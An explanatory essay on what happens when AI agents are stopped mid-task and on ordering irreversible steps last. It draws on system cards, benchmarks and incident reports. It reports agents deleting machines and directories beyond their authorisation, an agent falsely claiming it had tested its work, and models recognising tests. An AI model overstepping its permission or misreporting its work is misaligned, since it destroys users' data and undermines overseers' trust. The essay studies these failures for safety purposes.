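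## What is left behind if an agent is stopped halfway?

Stopping an agent prevents it from making further tool calls, but the tables it has created and the deletions it has scheduled remain in systems that keep following their own rules. A call already under way may also still take effect. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) found that in six widely used agent frameworks, this could happen after the framework had reported the run as cancelled.

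### Six moments to stop the shop's agent

Suppose the shop's owner stops the agent and nobody takes over. The first four rows of the table follow the original plan, in which the agent fills a new database table, deletes the old one and emails the customers. The fifth row follows the version that adds columns to the existing database table, and the sixth follows a rollout of a new address page to 1 per cent of customers.

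| When the agent stops | What persists | Who can clean it up | What happens if nobody does |
|---|---|---|---|
| While preparing, with 15,000 records copied | Part of a new table | Anyone with permission to drop it | Someone may later mistake it for a complete table |
| When everything is prepared | A full new table and 40,000 queued emails | Anyone who can drop the table and empty the queue | The new table goes out of date; the emails wait or go out, depending on the queue |
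| Between two final effects, with the old table deleted and no emails sent | Only the new table | Someone who can send the emails; only a backup can bring back the old table | Customers never learn that they should check their addresses |
| During a 48-hour grace period before the old table's deletion | Both tables | Someone who can cancel the deletion | The deletion goes ahead |
| Midway through an expand-contract migration, with half the older addresses copied | A complete old column and half-filled new ones | A developer, by finishing the copying or dropping the new columns | The website works but saves every new address twice |
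| Midway through a canary release | 400 customers on the new page | Whoever controls the feature flag | They stay on it, with or without a fault |

The canary row is less mild than it looks, because the 400 affected customers' exposure grows until someone ends the release. A release system that checks measurements by itself would restore the old version sooner, but if the agent was doing the checks, nobody is doing them now.

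### What silence means

A stopped agent sends no further instructions, so each system it was using handles the unfinished work by its own rules. A hotel's 15-minute hold on a room lapses, while a scheduled deletion goes ahead. Other effects, such as a transfer in doubt under two-phase commit or a stalled commit in Atomix, stay pending.

Under these rules, stopping an agent can have opposite effects. If the agent has only reserved something, stopping it amounts to an abort. If it has already scheduled the wrong table for deletion, stopping it removes the one participant that might have noticed and cancelled. Whether the shop's queued emails go out depends on what is holding them. A runtime that holds them until the task commits will never send them, but a relay that sends them after a ten-minute wait will email 40,000 customers even though the owner has stopped the agent.

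A scheduled deletion can go ahead even after someone tries to stop it. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, describes a customer who accidentally deleted a volume that a development database was still using. The customer tried to rescue it by attaching it to a running service. The command-line tool reported success, but the volume stayed frozen and kept its deletion date, and the customer lost the data. According to Railway's automated reply, the way to cancel the deletion was through a restoration link that the company had emailed to the account's administrators.

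### Leases

Engineers usually make silence mean abort by giving each pending change an expiry time. A lease is a permission that expires unless its holder keeps renewing it, like the one that Google's F1 servers held on their schema. For an agent it could work like this:

1. The agent stages a change, and the service holding the change grants a ten-minute lease.
2. The runtime renews the lease every three minutes while the agent is working.
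3. If the renewals stop, the service discards the change when the lease expires.

If the last renewal was at 10:06 and the owner stops the agent at 10:07, the change lapses at 10:16 without anyone having to remember to undo it.

A lease fails if a separate program keeps renewing it after the agent has stopped. It also fails if the service checks the lease only when granting it. An agent that loses its connection for 12 minutes may reconnect and try to commit without detecting that its lease has expired, so the service has to check again when the commit arrives.

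Short leases clear up abandoned work sooner, but they also abort good work during brief interruptions. They fit badly with human approval too, because if the owner takes two hours to approve the emails, something has to keep renewing a ten-minute lease.

A service could apply the same default to deletions by asking for a second confirmation after 48 hours and keeping the data if none arrives. That would protect the shop's old table, but it would be wrong for a customer's request to erase personal data, because the shop would break its promise whenever somebody forgot to confirm.

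### When lapsing is the dangerous default

Going back automatically is safe only while the old version is still complete. In stage 6 of the shop's migration, the website stops updating the old address column. If the switch to the new columns is on a lease and the agent stops a week into that stage, the website returns to the old column when the lease expires. By then, that column is more than a week out of date.

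Two reasonable defaults can also combine to cause a failure that neither would cause alone. Suppose the agent has switched the website to the new table on a 24-hour lease and scheduled the old table for deletion in 48 hours. If it stops then, the website goes back to the old table after a day, and that table is deleted a day later.

Sagas have the same difficulty after their pivot, such as the travel site's purchase of a non-refundable ticket. If the agent stops responding before the pivot, the task should be aborted. If it stops responding afterward, another program or person has to finish the task. They can do this only if the agent has recorded, outside its own memory, which steps are complete and which remain.

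### Restoring the agent does not restore the world

Someone who stops an agent may want to restart it later. Many systems save checkpoints for this purpose, which are copies of an agent's state at chosen moments. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Safe to Resume?*, examined 12 such systems and sorted them by what a checkpoint restores:

| What it restores | Examples | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
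| The framework's records, such as the conversation and completed steps | LangGraph, CrewAI | Files and running programs |
| The project's files, sometimes with part of the conversation | Cline, Hermes | Running programs and files elsewhere |
| The whole virtual machine, including memory and running programs | E2B | Everything outside that machine |

None of them restores the outside world. If an agent returns at time *t* to a checkpoint from an earlier time *c*, it continues from

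(restored parts as at *c*, other parts as they happen to be, outside world as at *t*),

and this combination may never have existed before. Suppose the shop's runtime saves a checkpoint at 12:00. The agent deletes the old table at 12:01, starts the emails at 12:02, and loses power at 12:06 after sending 16,000. Back at its checkpoint, the agent has no record of any email. If it carries on with its plan, it will email all 40,000 customers, 16,000 of them for the second time.

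The restored parts may not match each other either. Cline, a coding agent, lets its user restore the files but keep the current task history. The history might then record that the converted addresses passed their comparison, while the restored conversion script is an earlier version that mangles them.

Better checkpoints still can't undo everything a stopped agent has done. *Planarian* (2026) saves both the programs and the files in an agent's container, a sealed-off part of a machine, but it can't locally restore anything outside that container. *DeltaBox* (2026) timed several methods. E2B took 1.07 seconds to save a checkpoint and 0.42 seconds to restore one. A cruder method, which copied the files back and repeated the agent's earlier actions, took 14.2 seconds, about half of it on the repeats. If one of those actions had been sending an email, restoring the agent would have sent it again.

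### How a resumed agent pays twice

An idempotency key prevents duplicates only if the caller sends the same key again, and a language model may not. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that makes up a reference number, transfers $500 to Bob and then crashes. The framework restores the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent then makes up a different number, so the bank treats the request as new and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

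They tested this with a simulated bank. The agent paid twice in all 10 trials with a restore and in none of the 10 without one. This is good evidence that the restore caused the duplicate payments, but it doesn't show how common they are in practice, because the researchers had put the checkpoint just before the payment. They also found user reports of repeated or stale tool effects in all 12 frameworks they surveyed, including emails that CrewAI sent again and repeated charges in n8n, a tool for automating office work.

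The simplest remedy is to have the runtime generate the key and store it outside the checkpoint. For the shop's emails, the key could be "address check" plus the customer's number, which stays the same however often the agent restarts. Zheng and colleagues propose a more flexible method, in which a program would log every irreversible call and, after a restore, a second language model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same as a logged one, the agent would get the recorded reply and the action would not be repeated. If they differed, say in the recipient, the program would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. They had not yet built or tested this, and the second model could misjudge a match.

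Resuming a stopped agent can duplicate actions even when no language model is involved. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five frameworks resume, using fixed scripts in place of a model. LangGraph didn't repeat completed work after a pause for human approval, but it did after Khan killed the process. CrewAI repeated completed steps, contrary to its documentation. Khan also had several processes resume the same paused run at once. In 36 of 40 settings, every process carried out the action, which a person had approved only once. This could happen if an operator starts a second recovery program because the first seems slow.

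A runtime should therefore decide whether to resume. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) treats this as choosing a saved state to start from together with an action to take next. The newest state may be unsuitable because it failed a check. Even a sound state may allow no safe action if the interrupted call could already have taken effect. If no pair of state and action is acceptable, the runtime should stop and ask for review. In the paper's tests, an agent could start from a rejected version, repair it and still finish with a correct file, so a correct result doesn't prove that the restart was sound.

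*SecondChance* (2026), a benchmark of how agents recover from errors, lets a model act only after checking that the restored environment matches its record. The shop can't restore its customers' inboxes, but it can make an equivalent check by getting a list of accepted emails from the mail service. An agent that reads this list first will send only the remaining 24,000 emails.

### Abortable plans

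An agent could also prepare for being stopped. In *Abortable plans*, an entry on the AI alignment site Arbital, Yudkowsky (2016) calls a plan abortable if people can easily switch it to having "very low net impact on the world". His example is an AI that paints a car pink by building self-copying nanomachines. A shutdown button turns off the AI but may leave the nanomachines behind. For an abort button to work, the AI must build the nanomachines so that a single instruction, given at any time, makes them and all their copies destroy themselves with hardly any further action by the AI.

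The definition concerns the combined effect of the unfinished plan and the abort, and the abort needn't restore the earlier state exactly. It belongs with Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry on AI systems that carry out a task while avoiding large side effects of any kind. For the shop, an abort plan might be a short script that drops the new table, empties the email queue and cancels any scheduled deletion. The agent would write the script before starting work and update it as the task progressed.

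The condition "at any time" is hard to meet. The shop's plan meets it only until the agent deletes the old table. After that, no script can bring the net effect close to zero, and sending 40,000 apology emails would add to it. A task can't be abortable throughout if someone wants it to have a final effect.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, draws a similar distinction in a comment on *Let's See You Write That Corrigibility Tag*, a 2022 post about AI systems that accept correction. If an AI switches itself off promptly and shuts down the other systems it started, he ranks it above one that switches itself off but leaves them running. He ranks an AI that deliberately leaves debris below both.

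When someone stops an agent, it is safer for the runtime or a person to clean up with a script that somebody has already tested on a copy than to leave the cleanup to the agent. An agent that has to clean up before it stops has a reason to keep acting, and the misunderstanding that led someone to stop it may also affect the cleanup. At DataTalks.Club, the owner had already halted the faulty run when the agent, cleaning up what that run had left, deleted the live course platform.

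### Objecting before the task or during it

An agent may also stop because of its own doubts. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, January 2026), Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, says that Claude should ideally raise concerns before a task rather than abandon it midway, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. Similarly, a surgeon with concerns about an operation should decline it rather than stop partway through.

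The same document asks Claude to comply if Anthropic genuinely wants it to pause or stop, and calls this a "null action" that is rarely harmful. The surgeon example is about the model's own objections rather than an order from outside, but it still shows that stopping partway can do harm. If an order to stop arrives after the deletion but before the emails, the shop's customers are left uninformed. The agent should still obey, and report exactly what is unfinished so that a person can send the emails.

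The advice on timing is hard to follow when the reasons for concern appear only during the work. The shop's agent can't object to mangled addresses before it has converted any. But if it does all the reversible work first, it gets a second chance to object just before the deletion, when it has seen the results and stopping would still do little harm.

### Do more stages make a stop worse?

Dividing a task into stages creates more half-finished states and keeps the task in them for longer. Suppose something unrelated, such as an unpaid bill or a broken machine, stops the shop's agent once every 30 days on average. The two-hour conversion has about a 0.3 per cent chance of being interrupted. For the two-week migration the chance is

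1 − e^(−14/30) ≈ 37 per cent.

Whether this matters depends on what an interruption costs. If a developer notices the next day and spends £20 worth of time on it, the average cost per migration is about £7. If nobody notices for months and the shop then has to work out which of two columns is right, the interruption might cost £2,000, or about £750 per migration on average.

But the extra stages also catch faults. Suppose 10 per cent of conversions are faulty, a fault costs £20,000 once the old column has gone, and the extra stages catch half of them. The stages then save £1,000 on average, so the longer migration is worthwhile even if the shop neglects its interruptions. If only 5 per cent of conversions are faulty, the saving falls to £500, and a shop that neglects its interruptions would do better with the two-hour version.

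The objection therefore holds for routine changes that rarely go wrong, in organisations where nobody takes over an abandoned task. It is strongest for stages that get worse unattended, such as one in which an old column no longer receives updates, and weak for stages that can safely last for months, such as the one in which the website saves every address in both forms. It also depends on stops coming at random, but many come because someone has seen a fault, and then the shop needs an extra stage with a way back. The shop can avoid most of the remaining harm by choosing someone, before the agent starts, to finish or reverse the migration if the agent stops.

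## Do AI agents leave the irreversible step until last unprompted?

Little is known about how often AI agents leave the irreversible step until last without being told to, because benchmarks rarely score the order of steps. The evidence comes from tests of related behaviour, the reports AI companies publish with new models, and users who have lost data.

### What careful behaviour would look like

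Suppose the shop's owner tells an agent only to move the addresses to the new format and delete the old table. Four things in the agent's log would be evidence of care:

- Before deleting anything, it makes a backup that the deletion can't reach.
- It rehearses the conversion on a copy if one is available, even though nobody mentioned it.
- It fills and checks the new table before it removes the old one.
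- Just before the deletion, it confirms which table on which server the command will affect.

A tester could score an agent by the share of the reversible work it completes before its first irreversible step. An agent that converts all 40,000 records before deleting any scores 100 per cent, and one that finishes each customer before starting the next scores 0.0025 per cent. If nothing goes wrong, both leave the same tables and send the same emails, so a test that inspects only the final state can't distinguish them. A better test would include some addresses that the conversion mangles and check whether the originals survive. It would also include tasks with no irreversible step, to catch agents that look careful only because they ask about everything.

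### What the benchmarks measure

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) points out that most agent benchmarks score completed tasks and rarely isolate why an action fails. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviewed 80 safety benchmarks and found that most never state the requirements they test. If no requirement mentions backups, a good safety score doesn't show that the agent made any.

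Several benchmarks from 2026 test one part of careful behaviour, but none of these scores the order of steps:

- *OSGuard* (2026) has a guard model judge a proposed action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The guard sees the user's instruction, the current screen and that one action. Deleting the old table is fine once a checked copy exists and reckless before then, so the guard can judge it correctly only if the screen shows whether the copy exists.
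- *Designing for Doubt* (2026) records whether an agent asks before a sensitive or irreversible action. Its model judge has instructions to count any question before acting, so a question about formatting could count as much as a question about the deletion.
- BackBench, from *Human-Guided Harm Recovery for Computer Use Agents* (2026), has 50 scenarios that begin after an agent has already done harm. People compare pairs of recoveries and choose the better one, which tests repair rather than prevention.

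Another experiment, reported in *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026), tested how much checking helps when researchers impose it. Agents worked in simulated environments where software could measure unintended changes. Even a policy of verifying everything before acting let through about 24 per cent of the harmful actions that agents proposed. Checking the target therefore makes an agent safer only if the check is reliable.

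### Tests by the AI companies

The closest published test is in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), a report on the new model's abilities and risks. GPT-5.6 comes in three sizes, the largest of which is Sol. OpenAI gave each model a difficult task in a workspace, added changes that appeared to be the user's own work, and checked whether the model overwrote them.

| Model | Avoided overwriting | Avoided overwriting and completed the task |
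|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.83 | 0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.73 | 0.32 |

If these scores are shares of runs, Sol overwrote the user's work in 17 per cent and GPT-5.5 in 12 per cent. *GPT-5.6*, thezvi's review of the card, called this "a scary place to see performance going backwards". The comparison may be unfair to Sol, because OpenAI tested and released earlier models with extra instructions to be careful, but trained GPT-5.6 to avoid overwriting without them. Sol's score is therefore also more relevant to unprompted behaviour. The first column partly rewards inaction, since an agent that gives up early overwrites nothing. In 39 per cent of runs, Sol avoided overwriting but failed the task.

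OpenAI also tested whether models ask for confirmation while using a computer. Sol scored 0.98 on financial transactions and 0.99 on high-stakes messages. These scores are weak evidence that Sol would ask unprompted, because OpenAI includes rules about when to ask in the model's instructions.

*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, hugobowne's summary of Anthropic's findings, reports that Claude Opus 4.5 failed a test of destructive actions on production systems in 25 per cent of cases, Opus 4.6 in 8.2 per cent and Mythos Preview in 0.8 per cent. Mythos Preview was also less destructive than Opus 4.6 in a second test, which resampled parts of coding sessions. An agent can pass such tests by never doing anything destructive, so they don't measure how well it would plan a necessary deletion.

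### The GPT-5.6 deletions

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July 2026. The next day, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* (2026), Sol deleted most of the files in Matt Shumer's home directory before he stopped it. Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, was using Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a mode that gives it a lot of autonomy. During a cleanup, a sub-agent that was supposed to review the work ran "rm -rf", which deletes a folder and everything in it, on the whole home directory.

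Willison (2026) quotes the explanation by Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team. It involves HOME, a setting that holds the location of the user's home directory. The failure goes roughly like this:

1. The agent needs a temporary folder and tries to make HOME point to one.
2. It does its work.
3. It cleans up by deleting the folder that HOME points to, which turns out to be the user's real home directory.

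A likely reason is that a change to HOME lasts only for the session in which the agent makes it. If the cleanup runs in a new session, HOME points to the real directory again. The agent would have avoided the problem by giving the temporary folder its own name and leaving HOME unchanged.

Sottiaux said this happened most often when users ran Codex in full-access mode without its sandbox or auto-review. The sandbox limits what the agent can change, and auto-review checks for high-risk actions and rejects them. He called it an "honest mistake". According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, OpenAI described such deletions as extremely rare but said they shouldn't happen even in unprotected mode.

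HOME doesn't obviously explain every report. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) describes how the developer Bruno Lemos lost a production database after Sol ran "destructive integration tests" without being asked. Another developer, Joey Kudish, said the model had finished the task correctly and then started a cleanup, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

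Vaughan found that every reported deletion happened in full-access mode with no sandbox. This supports using the sandbox, but it doesn't mean the model is more careful inside one, because the same wrong command might fail there without anyone noticing or reporting it.

Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that in July OpenAI said it would update the standing instructions that Codex gives the model, steer users towards safer permissions and add safeguards to the software. By 20 August, Codex was verifying the target of every deletion command before running it, and OpenAI had closed a route to turning on full access by accident, according to Renascence's *OpenAI Fixes Codex Bug That Deleted User Files Without Consent* (2026). Daily News' *OpenAI Mitigates Codex File Deletion Issue Caused by GPT-5.6 Models* adds that Codex now has instructions not to reuse system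 settings such as HOME, and that OpenAI gave the model further safety training. These changes help the agent delete the right thing but don't affect when in a task it does so.

### What OpenAI had reported before the deletions

The day before Shumer lost his files, OpenAI published a system card warning that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. To estimate how Sol would behave, OpenAI took the opening parts of its staff's coding sessions and had both models continue them. Another model simulated the replies from outside tools, so nothing real was at risk. A monitor then graded each continuation for severity from 0 to 4.

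Severity 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without approval or turning off monitoring. Sol took such actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI found a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. OpenAI said the absolute rates were low. It suspected the increase came partly from Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings, and it saw stronger effects when instructions emphasised persistence.

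The simulation was fairly realistic. OpenAI showed a model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The model chose the simulated one 42 per cent of the time, and 50 per cent would mean it couldn't tell them apart.

In one case from OpenAI's internal monitoring, a user had authorised Sol to delete virtual machines 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 without asking, stopped the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that some unsaved work on machine 6 might be gone. Sol should have stopped when it couldn't find the names, and doing so would have done almost no harm.

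### What Anthropic found inside its models

Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, two versions of one model, reports that the model sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals. Anthropic examined the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while producing text, and concluded that the model represented these actions as transgressive while taking them, though its written reasoning doesn't always reveal this.

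This is evidence that such actions aren't always honest mistakes. It doesn't show that the model knew the actions were irreversible, because a forbidden action, such as reading a private file, can be easy to undo. It also doesn't show how often a model destroys something by accident with no such signal.

Although Mythos 5 is a more capable model, Anthropic rated its overall alignment as roughly equal to Claude Opus 4.8's and slightly behind Mythos Preview's. Anthropic's list of its shortcomings compared with human researchers includes a case in which it reported a production release as healthy without enough verification, and another in which it claimed to have tested its work from end to end when it hadn't. If an agent makes such a claim before deleting an old system, leaving the deletion until last doesn't help, because the owner believes that the new system works.

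Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July, found "no new concerning alignment properties". Four days later, an agent running Opus 5 reportedly emptied a live Supabase database. Both can be true, because a model can be well aligned overall and still misunderstand a command.

In its later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low". It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after models had broken into real systems during security tests. The change reflects Anthropic's lower confidence in its own assessment and doesn't measure how often the new models delete things.

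### Why nobody can calculate a rate

Incident reports can't show how often agents destroy data, because outsiders don't know how many cleanups agents perform. Ten lost home directories would be alarming in 10,000 cleanups but reassuring in a billion. People whose agent made a backup and checked the path have no reason to post about it. Some who lost data don't post either, while a spectacular loss gets a lot of attention, as Shumer's post did with 4.5 million views.

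Reports from users are also hard to verify. In a complaint to the developers of Codex, *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, the user lasertiger blames a later model, GPT-6 Sol, for losses of more than $10,000. The problem may not have ended with GPT-5.6, but one user's account can't show whether it has become rarer.

Companies can count the runs in their own tests, but ruling out rare failures takes many runs. If an agent fails with probability *p*, the chance of *n* runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*p*. A company therefore needs about 30,000 test deletions with no failures to be 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 deletions go wrong.

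Even that rate might be too high. A developer whose agent makes five permanent deletions a day makes 1,825 a year. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance of at least one wrong deletion in a year is

1 − 0.9999^1825 ≈ 17 per cent.

Among 100,000 such developers there would be about 50 wrong deletions a day. Most would presumably hit something less valuable than a home directory.

Simulated tests are also less reliable if the model recognises them as tests, and Anthropic found significant rates of such recognition in Mythos 5.

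### Three causes

An agent may destroy something because it doesn't know a step is irreversible, has the wrong target, or knows it shouldn't go ahead but does so anyway. Leaving the irreversible step until last helps less than one might expect in all three cases.

| Cause | Example | Would a better plan help? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent doesn't know that the step is final | Possibly the Supabase case, in which a planning command emptied the database | Yes, if the plan includes looking up or rehearsing unfamiliar commands |
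| The agent has the wrong target | Shumer's home directory; the PocketOS volume | Only if the plan includes a check of the target or a backup |
| The agent knows and goes ahead | Sol's substitute virtual machines | Little, unless something outside the agent enforces the plan |

An agent can't leave a step until last if it doesn't recognise the step as irreversible. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) argues that neither users nor agents can reliably predict what a command will do to files. Its example is "make", an ordinary command for building a program, which may run a hidden script that leaks and corrupts the user's private key. An agent that only sorts its steps by how dangerous they look would run "make" early, and a person who approves the command wouldn't know about the script either. Planning helps if the agent first reads the manual or runs the command on a disposable copy.

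In Shumer's case the cleanup was already the last stage of the work, but it targeted the wrong folder. Other companies' models make this kind of mistake too. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* attributes the deletion to a collision between variables, the named values that a program uses. Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* describes an earlier case, from October 2025, in which Claude Code began deleting from the top of a computer's file system. The operating system's protected files survived, but the user's files were gone. That user had not turned off the agent's permission checks.

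A check just before the deletion can catch such mistakes if it compares the real location with a record of what the agent created. If the agent made a folder called "tmp-4821" and the command is about to delete "/Users/matt", the two don't match and the runtime can block the command. The check in *Look Before You Leap* wouldn't help, because it tests whether a command is valid, and a command that deletes a home directory is valid. In the forum thread *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a user asks for deleted files to go to the Recycle Bin by default. Like any grace period, this would allow recovery when no check catches the wrong target.

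Sol had a list of three machines and deleted others, so it had enough information to know that it was exceeding its permission. It may still have believed they were the machines the user meant, which would make this partly a case of the wrong target. A plan that said what to do when a name was missing might have helped by giving the agent an alternative to guessing. But an agent that ignores the limits of its permission can also ignore its plan, so limiting its access or queuing its deletions would work better.

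The causes are hard to tell apart from outside because an agent's later explanation is unreliable. However, OpenAI found that Sol described planned deletions more explicitly in its reasoning than GPT-5.5 did. This makes the deletions easier for a monitor to catch and gives investigators better evidence of the agent's intent.

Some losses come instead from a deletion the agent never planned. *Data as Code* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a Windows user who asked Codex on 4 August to audit files from earlier sessions. One file contained Codex's own safety instructions, which included a destructive command. While Codex was reading the file, Bash, the program that runs typed commands, treated that text as a command and deleted the user's home directory.

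Putting the irreversible step last would not clearly have prevented any of the deletions in this section, though a rehearsal on a copy might have saved Lemos's database. That order would have helped most in cases like the reported outage at Amazon, where the agent had the right target but deleted it before building the replacement.

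## Can agents be trained to plan this way?

AI companies have trained agents to destroy less of their users' work, and test scores have improved. Leaving a necessary irreversible step until last is a different skill, and no published training method appears to reward it directly.

### Rewarding an agent for keeping the user's edits

OpenAI noticed that its Codex coding models were more likely to try something destructive when they found edits the user had made during the task. For example, an agent that finds an unfamiliar change in a file might reset the file to its last saved version and erase the user's work.

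OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes how the company used reinforcement learning to train the agent not to revert a user's edits. In this kind of training, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and the behaviour in high-scoring attempts becomes more likely. A second model played the user and made conflicting edits while the agent worked. The agent earned a reward if it left those edits in place.

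OpenAI built the overwriting test to measure the effect, and later used it on GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) adds a harder test, in which the agent has to remove its own changes after a long session without undoing the user's.

| Model | Destructive actions avoided | Own changes reverted perfectly | User's work preserved while reverting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 0.66 | – | – |
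| GPT-5.1-Codex | 0.70 | – | – |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 0.75 | – | – |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

It is hard to tell how much the simulated user contributed. OpenAI first reports this training for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, whose avoidance score was 0.05 higher than its predecessor's. But the score had already risen 0.04 from GPT-5-Codex to GPT-5.1-Codex. GPT-5.2-Codex had the same training, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), and gained only another 0.01. OpenAI changes many things between models and published no comparison with the same model trained without this method.

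New instructions may also explain the largest jump, from 0.76 to 0.88. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports the same training again, but also new instructions in Codex's command-line program to resolve conflicting edits with the user before continuing. When OpenAI stopped relying on extra cautious instructions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83.

These gains can be narrow, as the harder test shows. GPT-5.3-Codex did well at leaving the user's edits alone but almost never cleaned up its own changes perfectly, and it was worse at this cleanup than GPT-5.2-Codex. GPT-5.5 did much better after OpenAI trained it on that skill.

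Both tests measure what survives in a coding workspace, not whether the agent made a backup, rehearsed on a copy or checked its work before deleting anything. They also don't cover emails, payments or live databases.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI tested more kinds of harm for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tasks in workplace software for email, messaging, sales and project management. The instructions were ambiguous, several items looked alike and the permissions were complicated, but every task could be completed safely. OpenAI ran the tasks with and without a confirmation policy, written instructions about when to pause and get the user's approval.

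| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Astra, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any misaligned outcome | 18.8% | 3.4% | 8.0% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 6.8% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 1.7% | 8.4% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The rates for particular outcomes probably count only the tasks in which that outcome could occur, since one of them exceeds the overall rate.

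OpenAI trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions, and the model did better without the written policy than Sol did with it. For destructive actions alone, though, the policy brought Sol's rate down to zero too. OpenAI changed Astra's training from the earliest data to the final grading, so nobody outside the company can tell which change helped. OpenAI reports that Astra had unintended outcomes 89 per cent less often than Sol on a separate computer-use benchmark.

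Every task had a safe route, so an agent could do well by taking it. The shop's task has none, because the owner wants the old table deleted.

### Robots that learn to go back

Researchers began working on this before language models could use tools. A robot learning by trial and error needs someone to put everything back after each attempt, and some mistakes, such as dropping a part off the table, end the session. Eysenbach and colleagues (2017), in *Leave No Trace*, had a robot learn two behaviours at once, one to do the task and one to return to the starting position. The second also yields an estimate, Q, of how well a return would go if the robot took action *a* in state *s*. The robot takes the action only if

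Q(s, a) ≥ a set minimum.

Otherwise it abandons the attempt and goes back. In simulated tasks, this reduced the number of manual resets and irreversible mistakes.

The method depends on the robot having learned how to get back, which it can't learn by practice if there is no way back. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tested it and several later methods in environments with a trap, and gradually made the trap harder to leave. As the trap became irreversible, every method that had to learn without outside resets ended up in it more often. None of them got stuck in a version with the same geometry but a reversible trap, so the cause was irreversibility and not the difficulty of the movements.

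Grinsztajn and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, estimated reversibility without having the agent practise returning to earlier states. They trained a neural network on shuffled pairs of moments from recorded behaviour to predict which came first. If a vase is whole in one picture and broken in the other, the order is obvious, so the change is probably irreversible. If the network can only guess, the change probably happens in both directions. An agent can then reject actions whose results look too hard to reverse. In one test world, such an agent reached its goal without trampling the grass, although nobody had told it to protect the grass.

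This estimate can be wrong for office work. A new table is always empty before it is full, so the network would learn that filling a table is irreversible, even though anyone can empty it again. The network would also rate deleting a table the same whether or not a backup exists, unless the backup was visible in its data.

*Learning to Undo* (2025) combines an estimate of reversibility with an explicit rollback. In two small test environments, this cut catastrophic failures and illegal actions by more than 99 per cent and raised total reward by roughly 55 to 66 per cent compared with Q-learning, a standard method. When the researchers removed parts of the system, they found that rollback was the critical part, and that estimating the order of states was harmful without it. This is discouraging for an agent that sends emails, because it can't roll them back.

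### Learning from users' complaints

For language-model agents, *POLAR* makes much the same check before each tool call, but without training the model. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) is a closer successor in training. In it, the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's Qwen models, used real users' reactions as a training signal.

Researchers labelled 125,528 sessions with coding agents. After the opening request, 20.0 per cent of users' messages were negative, 3.5 per cent were positive and the rest were neutral. One category of complaint, "overaction", covers agents that did more than the user had asked. A typical reply was "Revert it". The researchers then trained a model to make work that users had accepted more likely and work that they had rejected less likely. On tasks the model solved, its scores improved by between 0.5 and 6.8 per cent on six kinds of fault, including overaction.

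However, users complain about damage they can see. Suppose 10 per cent of address conversions are faulty. An agent that deletes the old table first will do no harm nine times in ten, and the owner will go on to the next request. The training treats that as a neutral reaction, so the reckless order goes unpunished in most sessions.

The Qwen Team also wrote a detailed scoring guide for judging agents when no user has replied. Agents lose points for unauthorised deletions, for changes that are hard to roll back, and for asking too many questions. The guide has no item for the order of steps, and the team used it to evaluate the trained models, not to train them.

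### Avoiding a step and leaving it until last

The careful agent converts and checks all the shop's records before it deletes the old table. Another agent deletes as it goes, and a third converts everything and never deletes anything.

None of the three agents has reverted an edit by the user, so all three would get the same score from the reward that OpenAI gave its Codex models. A reward for avoiding destruction would favour the agent that never deletes anything, even though it hasn't done what the owner asked. A test of the final result would fail that agent but couldn't distinguish between the other two. *Leave No Trace* wouldn't allow the deletion at any point in the task, because it can't be undone.

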